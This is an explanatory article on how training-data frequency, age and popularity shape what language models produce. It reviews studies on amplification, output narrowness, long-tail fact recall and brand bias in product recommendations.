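# Whether AI outputs return to frequent and older material, and how training data causes it

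## Three claims about frequent, old and repeated outputs

A large language model is a program that produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, such as web pages, books, computer code and encyclopedia articles. The model's training distribution is the share of that writing that each topic, phrase, source and date makes up. Some names appear hundreds of millions of times and others once, and people have had longer to write about old things than about new ones. Researchers and critics have asked how far this unevenness carries over into what models write.

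Critics often make several complaints at once. Fortune's article on image generators, *Visual elevator music* (2026), describes systems that compress meaning "toward what is most familiar", which links familiarity to a loss of variety. VentureBeat's opinion piece *Generative inbreeding and its risk to human culture* says these systems have a "strong backward-looking bias" and warns that this could stifle culture. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes an architecture designed to "reduce variance and converge on the statistical mean".

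These remarks mix at least three claims. The frequency claim is that outputs favour whatever occurred often in training. The age claim is that outputs favour what is old. The narrowness claim is that a set of outputs has less variety than the training text. Any one can be true without the other two, so evidence for one does not by itself support the others. The phrase "statistical mean" fits none of them well, because when the possible answers are names or facts, there is no mean, only a most common answer. Telling the claims apart requires some knowledge of how a model gets its probabilities.

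### From training text to output

Models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as fragments that a system might treat as separate tokens. The model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

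Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next token. An algorithm runs the model over real passages and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The algorithm is designed to lower the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

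Suppose that 1,000 training texts answer the same question, 900 of them with "A" and 100 with "B". If the model gives A the probability p, and B the rest, its average loss on the answer is

L(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.9, where the loss is about 0.325. An even split between the answers would give a loss of 0.693. A model that put 0.99 on A would have a loss of 0.470, because the hundred texts that give B would then add so much to it. If the model were completely certain of A, the loss would be infinite.

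*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) explains that the same holds for any context. If nothing restricted what the model could represent, it would reach the lowest loss by giving each token a probability equal to the share of cases in which that token followed the context in the training text. This would be proportional reproduction, in which the model produces each answer about as often as the training text contains it. The pretraining objective therefore favours the common answer, but only up to its share in the training text.

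Real models come near this target for some strings and miss it for others. Izzo compared the Pythia models, an open series with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with the text they were trained on. The test strings were drawn as evenly as possible from bins grouped by length and frequency. For 20% of them, the model's probabilities for what comes next almost perfectly matched how often each continuation followed in the text. Many of the worst mismatches involved strings that occur only once or twice, so that whatever followed has a share of 100% or 50%, which a good model should not copy. The mismatches on strings with at least 10,000 occurrences and many common continuations are more interesting. Among frequent strings, the fit was worse when the continuations were more varied (a rank correlation of 0.81 in the largest model). In the examples of this kind that Izzo prints, the model's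 probabilities are more spread out than the text's.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found an error in the same direction in longer passages. The output of models that had only been pretrained grew more random as it got longer, because each odd token became part of the input for the next prediction.

A model that has had only this kind of training is a base model. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes the usual next steps. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good answers (instruction tuning), then on answers ranked from better to worse, and then with rewards for outputs that a program can check. Preference training rewards outputs that people or other models rate higher. From that stage on, the model is no longer trained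 to match the shares in a body of text, and if raters prefer familiar-sounding answers (typicality bias), its outputs can shift towards such answers too.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints an OpenAI chart that shows the change. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Afterwards, they matched less closely. This evidence is indirect because the chart concerns correctness, not shares of text. Cao and colleagues measured spread directly and found that instruction tuning reduced it, and reduced it too much in the largest models.

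The last step, sampling, happens when someone uses the model. In the example above, drawing answers according to the learned probabilities gives A nine times in ten, while always taking the most likely answer, the mode, gives A every time. Only the rule for choosing differs, not the model. Lowering a setting called temperature moves the output from the first result toward the second.

### Measuring amplification and narrowness

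Always answering A is a case of amplification, which means producing the common answer more often than its share of the training text. Amplification can be measured as a difference or a ratio. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, subtract the share in the training data from the share in the output, which gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 here. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) divides a feature's rate in model output by its rate in human text, which gives 1.11 for A and zero for B. The ratio is more useful for rare features. If a phrase rises from 0.01% of texts to 0.1%, the difference is only 0.09 percentage points, but the phrase has become ten times as common.

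Liu and colleagues also ran a direct test, using survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's answer made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained three base models on them using five methods. With all five methods, the models' answers to the questions covered in training were more lopsided than the training data.

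As the 900/100 example shows, scoring only each model's top answer could produce that result even from a perfectly proportional model. But the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full distribution of answers. When the models reasoned before answering, however, their answers came close to the shares in the data.

Narrowness needs a measure of its own. The collision probability is the chance that two outputs drawn at random are the same. If the possible answers have shares p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, it is the sum of their squares:

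C = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If the model in the example reproduces A and B proportionally, two draws are both A with probability 0.81 and both B with probability 0.01, so C = 0.82. If the model always answers A, C = 1. If it splits evenly between two answers, C = 0.5, and if it splits evenly among a thousand, C = 0.001.

In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for strings of random characters from a set of 95. If a model used all 95 equally often, the collision probability, which is the chance that two randomly drawn characters match, would be about 0.011. One model, Kimi-K2.5, used only 29 of the characters, so its collision probability was at least 1/29, or about 0.034.

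The collision probability does not show which answer dominates. A model that always answered B would also score 1, even though its training text favored the other answer. The measure also does not work directly on long outputs, because two stories almost never match word for word. For these, researchers count a single feature, such as the hero's name, or score how similar two texts are.

### Zipf's law and the long tail

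Training text contains far more than two answers, and some occur much more often than others. In a large text, a word's count is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. This is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described it in the 1930s, although *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it to a 1916 publication by Estoup.

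Zipf's law is an approximation. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 English texts in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, and one version fitted over 40% of the collection. How steeply counts fall with rank also varies with the material. Counts are proportional to 1 over the rank raised to some power, and Cao and colleagues measured that power at 0.92 for Wikipedia text, 1.11 for amateur stories and 1.5 for computer code.

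Names follow a similar curve. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted mentions of countries in the training text of OLMo-2, a fully open model, and found 441 million for China and 6.8 million for Luxembourg. This count is called the name's exposure. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same lopsided shape for several other types of entity. The many items that each occur rarely are called the long tail. According to *LMEnt* (2025), 99.7% of the entities in Wikipedia are outside the most heavily linked group.

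The tail of less frequent items makes up much of the text as well as most of the items. If a million items followed Zipf's law exactly, the thousand most frequent would account for about 52% of all mentions and the other 999,000 for about 48%.

A weak form of the frequency claim is easy to confirm, because a model that mentioned countries in exact proportion to its training data would still mention China about 65 times as often as Luxembourg. Finding many well-known things in a model's outputs therefore does not show that the model favours them beyond their share. Only a comparison with the counts in the training data can show that.

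### Cases that separate the claims

Suppose a country renames its capital, and the change attracts so much coverage that 900 of 1,000 training texts use the new name and 100 use the old one. A model that uses the new name nine times in ten favours the more frequent name but not the older one. Its output is also no less varied than the training texts, because the chance that two randomly chosen texts use the same name (the collision probability) is 0.82 in both.

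Chan and colleagues found an effect of frequency that likewise has nothing to do with age or narrowness. They trained small models from scratch and asked them which of two countries was larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country they had seen mentioned more often. A model following that rule would wrongly choose France over Brazil, because France is mentioned about three times as often despite having about a fifteenth of the area. Evening out the mentions in the training text weakened this early tendency, which is good evidence that the differences in frequency caused it. Further training reduced the tendency but did not completely remove it.

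A hypothetical museum that has moved illustrates the age claim. Of 1,000 texts that give its address, 600 have the new one and 400 the old, but the model gives the old address six times in ten. It therefore favours the older answer even though the newer one is more frequent in the texts. The collision probability is 0.52 for both the texts and the outputs, so the outputs are no less varied. Age and frequency are seldom this easy to separate in real cases, because an older answer has usually had time to appear in more texts. A researcher needs dates as well as counts to tell their effects apart.

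Suppose the training text mentions 83 long-established café names twelve times each and a name coined last year four times. When asked to name a café, the model outputs the new name eight times out of ten. The collision probability rises from about 0.012 in the text to at least 0.64 in the output, even though the most common output is both the rarest and the newest name in the text.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara. Those words are uncommon in both published literature and pretraining text.

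Narrowness is also a property of a set of outputs, so it can't be detected from a single one. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) found that stories from leading models were close to individual human stories but resembled one another more than human stories do.

### Tendencies under ordinary prompts

All three claims are about what models tend to produce when people ask in ordinary ways, not what they can produce. In the 900/100 example, a user who sampled ten times from the proportional model would have a 65% chance of seeing B at least once, and a user who asked for the minority answer might get it on the first try.

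A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model's outputs much more repetitive. Fortier and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B complete a metaphor about time. After a plain introduction, the completions varied, comparing time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the same introduction began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, 87% of the completions made time a river. The parameters were the same in both cases, so the model could still produce varied answers, and the prompt determined whether it did. In a preliminary analysis, how often a phrase appeared in the pretraining text did not by itself predict whether the outputs would converge on it.

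Prompts can also make outputs more varied. Guo and colleagues had models write two random strings, compare them character by character and turn the result into a random number. In 24 of 25 combinations of model and target distribution, the resulting numbers matched the target more closely than when models gave a number directly or used a single string. For stories, however, Thennal D K and Hatzel found that neither telling models what to avoid nor changing the temperature made a meaningful difference to how alike the stories were.

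## Frequency: why models know common things better than rare ones

Models answer questions about common things more accurately than questions about rare ones because they have limited chances to learn each fact during training and limited parameters to store it. Without these limits, a model that reproduced its training text in proportion would mention Luxembourg far less often than China, but it could answer questions about Luxembourg just as accurately. If all ten documents that name a small-town library's architect agree, the model gets the lowest loss by giving that name a probability near 1 in that context, just as it would if ten thousand documents agreed.

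### How repetition gets a fact into the parameters

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps. Each time a fact occurs in the training data, a step makes that fact slightly more probable, though later steps on other text can undo part of the change. A fact that occurs 10,000 times gets 10,000 of these adjustments, while one that occurs ten times gets ten. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.5 to nearly 1 lowers the loss by about 0.69 per occurrence, which adds up to about 6,900 for the common fact and 7 for the rare one. So when the parameters cannot fit both, fitting the common fact lowers the total loss more.

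Language models learn how common single words are before they learn how common longer sequences are. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 model snapshots saved at different points in training with word counts from the models' own training text. Early in training, the probability a model gave a word mostly tracked how common the word was overall. Later, the probability tracked how often the word followed the one before it, then the two before it, and so on up to five-word sequences, while the match with overall frequency weakened. The order was the same in three architectures and in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

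Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in these probabilities: a word's overall frequency, its frequency after the preceding words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. This result applies to ordinary prose. It is weak evidence about models' factual knowledge, because the test sentences had no capitalized words after the first word, which excluded nearly all names.

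The clearest measurements of how frequency affects a model's knowledge of facts come from experiments with invented facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on made-up biographies and used the models' accuracy to calculate how many bits of information they had stored. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, so it took about 16 bits, and a whole biography took roughly 50. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, models of all sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, models with the GPT-2 design stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of roughly four million people after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only two million after 100.

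The model with the lower figure could have stored twice as much, but it had not seen the facts often enough. Junk text in the training data makes this worse. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. With the same junk but 1,000 exposures, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than in a junk-free run with 100 exposures. Models thus learn frequent facts from noisy text much better than rare ones. Labeling also matters, since putting a marker, much like a web domain name, at the start of every useful passage cut the twentyfold loss to a twofold one.

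Models also misestimate the probability of rare word sequences, whether or not these state a fact. This is hard to show for English because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) therefore treated the output of one trained model as an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute exactly. They trained new models on a million sentences from it and tested them on 500,000 others. The models gave these new sentences too little probability, especially the rarest ones. For sentences in the training set, the error disappeared after about five passes through the data, however improbable the sentence was.

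LeBrun and colleagues found that the models gave too much probability to garbled sentences, whereas amplification would require the missing probability to go to common ones. This fits the results of Izzo and of Cao, Valiant and Liang, who found that pretrained models spread probability too widely. More training data reduced the underestimation without removing it. A model can be bad at rare things without favoring common ones, so tests of recall need to examine the wrong answers as well as count them.

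### Early tests of recall

The first large studies of real facts appeared in late 2022. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts were rough, since only 33% of a sample of 300 documents that the researchers checked by hand contained enough to answer the question, though another 27% contained something relevant.

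Questions about rare things do not seem to be inherently harder, since people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of a large web collection in total, and trained a second model on the rest. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost few, most of which the original model had already got wrong. This is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers, but it does not show how much each additional document helps, because the experiment removed all the relevant documents for each sampled question.

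These studies suggested that scaling up would be an impractical way to teach models rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of their size. Extending this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model had. Collecting more text also looked unlikely to help much, because different collections covered the same facts poorly.

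Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that scale helped even less with rare subjects. They tested models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions they wrote, and used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. On the 4,000 least popular questions, two open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Nearly all the gains from scale were on popular subjects. Some correct answers on rare subjects were probably guesses, since a person's name can hint at a country and models often gave the most common answer to a type of question, such as "red" for a color.

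### How far scale has narrowed the gap

Larger models have since done better on rare facts than the PopQA results suggested they would. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The most common topic was climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalog, and the rarest was preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated system checked whether each reference was real and relevant and gave it a score from 0 to 1. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, this formula fitted the scores best:

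quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one topic has a tenth as many works as another, the sum in the brackets is 0.46 lower. A model about twice as large would make up the difference, because 1.48 × log₁₀(2) is about 0.45.

The formula also shows why people can disagree about whether scale is closing the gap.

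| Model size | Topic with 1,000,000 works | Topic with 100 works | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 2.0 |

The larger model does far better on the rare topic, and the ratio of the common-topic score to the rare-topic score falls from five to two. But the gap in points doubles, and it starts to shrink only when the common-topic score nears its ceiling.

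The largest model in the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. That is about 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is a large increase but far smaller than the factor of six million for BLOOM. The comparison with BLOOM is loose because the tasks are different.

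The formula leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, and the catalog counts are only a proxy for the training text, which the researchers could not see. A topic with 32 works also gives a model fewer real references to find, which would lower its score even if it knew each work equally well. Citation counts also suggest that models recall frequently cited works more easily, and this evidence does not depend on topic size. The real papers that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model's recalled papers were typically less cited.

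Model size seems to matter more than better training methods for knowing rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models of known size on 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The test did not detect that newer models knew more than older ones of the same size, even though newer models are much better at reasoning. Li argues that facts are harder to compress than skills. For example, a model can't work out the year a club was founded, so it has to store it. If 500 years are plausible, storing the right one takes about 9 bits regardless of the model's design.

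Part of the neat relation with model size comes from how Li chose the questions. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly but a stronger one missed, which favors questions on which bigger models do better. This filter probably matters less for the finding about release dates.

The gap between frequent and rare entities also appears when models write at length. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 was more accurate than smaller Llama and Qwen models at every level of popularity, and the smaller models showed a roughly twofold gap. Larger models therefore know about much rarer entities, but they still fail on some. According to Li, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a computer scientist's field and one real work, co-author or employer when the scientist had 10 to 50 citations.

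### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but did not produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer. The model then either completed the sentence or answered a question about it, without reasoning first. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

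Google's Gemini-3-Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Among the stored facts, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The gap in recall was about four times the gap in storage. In small models, storage was still a serious problem. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

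Letting the models reason before answering helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. None of the questions needed several steps of inference, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helped models retrieve facts they already held.

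The test for whether a model knew a fact was stricter than the test for whether it had stored it, though. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks that gave the original passage as a cue, but as known only if the model passed all four other tasks. A weakly stored fact could therefore count as stored but not as known. The results may partly reflect how firmly the model stored a fact, which would again depend on exposure, rather than a separate failure to find it.

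These results also seem to conflict with Li's, where size still limits what the largest models know. This is most likely because the two studies sampled different parts of the long tail. Even the subject of a little-viewed Wikipedia page is prominent enough to have one, and many websites copy Wikipedia. There may be almost no text anywhere about a computer scientist with a dozen citations. When the leading models get a Wikipedia fact wrong, it is mainly because they fail to recall something they have stored, while many facts about obscure researchers are probably missing from the models altogether.

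### Common answers in place of correct ones

Models often make fluent but false statements about rare topics instead of expressing uncertainty, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). These false statements can draw on very common material. In the test of scholarly references, Qwen3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in the references for all 24 topics. An even smaller Llama model gave nine political science references, and eight of them were the same 1971 book with different publication years.

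Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested whether common words displace correct answers. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and counted how many of its training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and each possible answer. When asked where the film *La Promesse* was made, GPT-J answered France. The correct answer is Belgium, but the title appeared with France in 3,420 documents and with Belgium in 87. When asked who owned Bell Labs, it answered Google instead of Nokia. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744.

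In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct one did. This share rose from 15% when the correct answer was among the words that appeared most often with the subject to 95% when it was among those that appeared least often. The 95% is weaker evidence than the individual examples and the 38%, because when nearly every other word appears with the subject more often than the correct answer does, nearly any error counts as displacement, even a random one. In most errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject no more often than the correct one did.

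Words that frequently appear with a subject are often the correct answers to questions about it, which helps explain why a model would rely on them. When Kang and Choi limited the choices to plausible answers for each type of question, picking the word that appeared most often with the subject was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J. The link between co-occurrence and accuracy remained in larger models, including GPT-4, and after further training on facts.

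These errors are not strictly amplification, because "France" was not necessarily the majority answer in the training text. Most documents that mention both *La Promesse* and France do not say that France made the film. The model seems to have relied on how often the two are mentioned together, rather than on how often the text says France made the film.

### Frequency when the answer is in the prompt

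In all these tests the model has to recall a fact. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that frequency matters even when the prompt contains everything needed to answer. One task used a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so every coded message has exactly one correct solution. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

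Accuracy also depended on how common the task itself was. Pig Latin is a children's word game that rearranges the letters of words. GPT-4 was right 42% of the time when translating into its most common form and 23% of the time with a rare form that was no more complicated. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the improbable versions of tasks are harder for models, not that models cannot do them. They used simple prompts and note that other prompts can raise accuracy substantially.

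Reasoning raised accuracy but did not remove the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the cipher task with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. The ratio between the two scores was about two, down from about four for GPT-4, but the gap grew from 38 to 45 percentage points. The same thing happens in the formula for scholarly references as models get larger. o1 also tended to use more tokens on improbable answers. Much stronger reasoning models have since appeared, so these numbers may not reflect the size of the effect today.

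### Signs of frequency inside the model

Part of a model's preference for common words comes from its last layer, which represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called dimensions. The model also has a list of the same length for every token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Higher scores become higher probabilities. A dimension with a very large value can raise the scores of many tokens at once.

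Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined eight models and found that each had between 4 and 38 dimensions with extreme values for most inputs. Pythia-12b had 36. When the researchers set those 36 to zero, the share of next words the model predicted correctly fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. Removing 36 random dimensions instead changed almost nothing. When they kept only the 36 outlier dimensions and set the other 5,084 to zero, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and 15,272 of its 50,000 predictions were "the".

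The outlier dimensions act as a default that makes common tokens more likely in most contexts. When a rarer token fits the context better, the other dimensions together outweigh them. The outlier dimensions develop early in training, after a first phase in which the model predicts frequent words by other means. This fits the order of learning that Michaelov and colleagues observed.

Pythia-12b predicted too many frequent words with the outlier dimensions in place and too few without them. Some excess is expected, because the researchers counted only the model's top prediction. Five of the eight models clearly followed the pattern, while OPT, Gemma and Stable LM departed from it in different ways. The mechanism concerns words such as "the" and "in", so it does not explain why a model would name France instead of Belgium.

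### Copied counts and general rules

If models relied only on how often a phrase appeared in training, they would have no basis for handling very rare phrases. People often use rules in such cases. English speakers say "bread and butter" because they have heard the words in that order, but for pairs they have seldom heard, they follow general preferences, such as putting the shorter word first.

Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested eight models, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, on 594 such pairs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two orders of a pair, and checked whether the difference matched how often each order occurs in a large collection of text or what the general preferences would predict. In all eight models, the difference matched the counts and the general preferences had no detectable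 effect, even for rare pairs such as "alibis and excuses", where people rely heavily on those preferences.

The study cannot show that the models had failed to learn the rules, because most of the pairs had probably appeared in their training data, and a model might use a rule only for pairs absent from that data. Houghton and colleagues also describe work in which models did generalize. Misra and Mahowald found that a model trained on about as much text as a person encounters learned that "a beautiful five days" is natural and "a five beautiful days" is not, even with no phrases of that type in its training text. It did so partly by extending what it had learned from phrases like "a few days".

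Models do not copy the counts exactly, either. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models in several languages reliably prefer the usual order but are less consistent about how strong the preference should be. The researchers could read that strength from the models' internal states, and altering the states accordingly changed the models' preferences. So the models held more information about the counts than their outputs showed.

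The clearest example of models learning both rules and frequencies comes from a very small language, the numbers from zero to two million written out in English words. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) trained models on these numbers in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*. A model that saw only a tenth of the numbers produced badly formed ones less than 1% of the time, so it must have learned the grammar of number words and not just a list. It also learned how often different numbers occurred when the wording gave a clue, such as when frequency depended on the last digit. It failed when frequency depended on whether a number was divisible by three, which the wording does not reveal.

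Even with the grammar in place, the models gave too much probability to "one" as a complete number. The word often appears inside longer numbers, such as "one hundred and nine", and the models did not fully separate those uses from the cases where "one" stands alone.

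## Popularity: which people, products and works models choose

Popularity is the amount of attention people pay to something, and researchers measure it with page views, sales, ratings or citations. It differs from exposure, which is the number of mentions in the training text, and from quality, which is how well a thing serves its purpose. A spare part listed on a million catalog pages has high exposure even if hardly anyone reads about it. A child's car seat can get a lot of attention because it is dangerous.

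Popularity bias means favoring well-known items over lesser-known ones that are equally good or relevant. Choosing a well-known item is not always a fault, since a famous film may be the best choice for a particular viewer. A model can learn that something is popular only from text that mentions it often or describes it as popular. We would therefore expect a model's preferences to follow an item's exposure in text when that differs from its actual popularity.

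### Judgments of popularity and training counts

Developers seldom publish their training text, so it is hard to measure how often a name appears in it. The OLMo models are an exception. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of training text for two of them, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They drew 5,000 names of each of five types (people, places, organizations, art and products) from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and counted how often each name and its unambiguous variants occurred. They kept the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent names of each type, 2,000 in all.

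The researchers measured popularity by Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the training text ends. They also asked the models to give each name a popularity score from 0 to 1,000 and, separately, to say which of two names was more popular. They turned the pairwise answers into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each name a strength s and assumes that name i is chosen over name j with probability sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

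The table shows how closely each measure's ranking matched the ranking by exposure, averaged over the five types. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure | All names | Least exposed | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
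| 7B model, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |

The correlations for all names are high partly because the researchers left out the names between the two extremes. A judge who could tell the 200 most exposed names from the 200 least exposed, but ordered each group at random, would still get a correlation of about 0.75. This is because the ranks from 1 to 400 have a variance of about 13,333, and the difference between the groups accounts for 10,000 of it.

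Within each group, where the figures are more informative, the models' pairwise judgments follow exposure more closely than page views do. The difference is largest for rare names, although the correlation of 0.3 is still weak and varies by type. The 7B model reached 0.541 for rare products and 0.146 for rare people. Page views may also be a poor measure for rare names, since a few visits can reorder pages that almost nobody reads.

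These results fit the idea that models judge popularity by how often they have seen a name, but they do not settle it. Every correlation in the table involves exposure, and none compares the models' judgments with page views, so the table cannot show directly whether the judgments follow exposure or page views more closely. Mozafari and colleagues also did not retrain a model on altered counts, as Chan and colleagues did with countries. They asked which name was more popular, and the number of mentions is a sensible guide to that. A model could answer such questions well and still ignore popularity when asked to recommend a good moisturizer.

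### Products with equal and unequal specifications

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend moisturizers and three other kinds of skincare product. Each list had ten products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and active ingredients. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random.

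On average, a small advantage was enough to overturn the lead. When an invented brand had a rating 0.1 star higher, it won 64% of the time, up from 6% with equal ratings. Chu and Hou drew a straight line between those two results and estimated that a 0.075-star advantage would let it win half the time. A price cut of about 7%, or 1.6 times as many reviews, would do the same. When the invented product was clearly better, it won about 97% of the time.

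The average combines very different results from individual models, however. With the extra 0.1 star, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Larger rating advantages raised its share with Claude only to about 42%. Claude usually chose the known brand over the better-rated one, so the threshold of 0.075 star does not apply to it.

Chu and Hou also calculated that brand explained 1.2% of the variation in how the models ranked products, against 82.4% for rating, price and reviews. Products with high specifications ranked first whatever their brand, and those with low specifications ranked near the bottom. Among products with middling specifications, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 and the invented ones 5.6, so a test with more of these products would have given brand a larger share.

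Advertising copy could have the same effect as a real advantage. When one invented brand's description cited a made-up clinical trial or similar authority, models chose that brand 73% of the time with otherwise equal specifications. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the models went back to choosing the real brand, in 94% of trials. A smaller test with USB cables and batteries gave similar results to the skincare test, both when specifications were equal and when the rival was slightly better.

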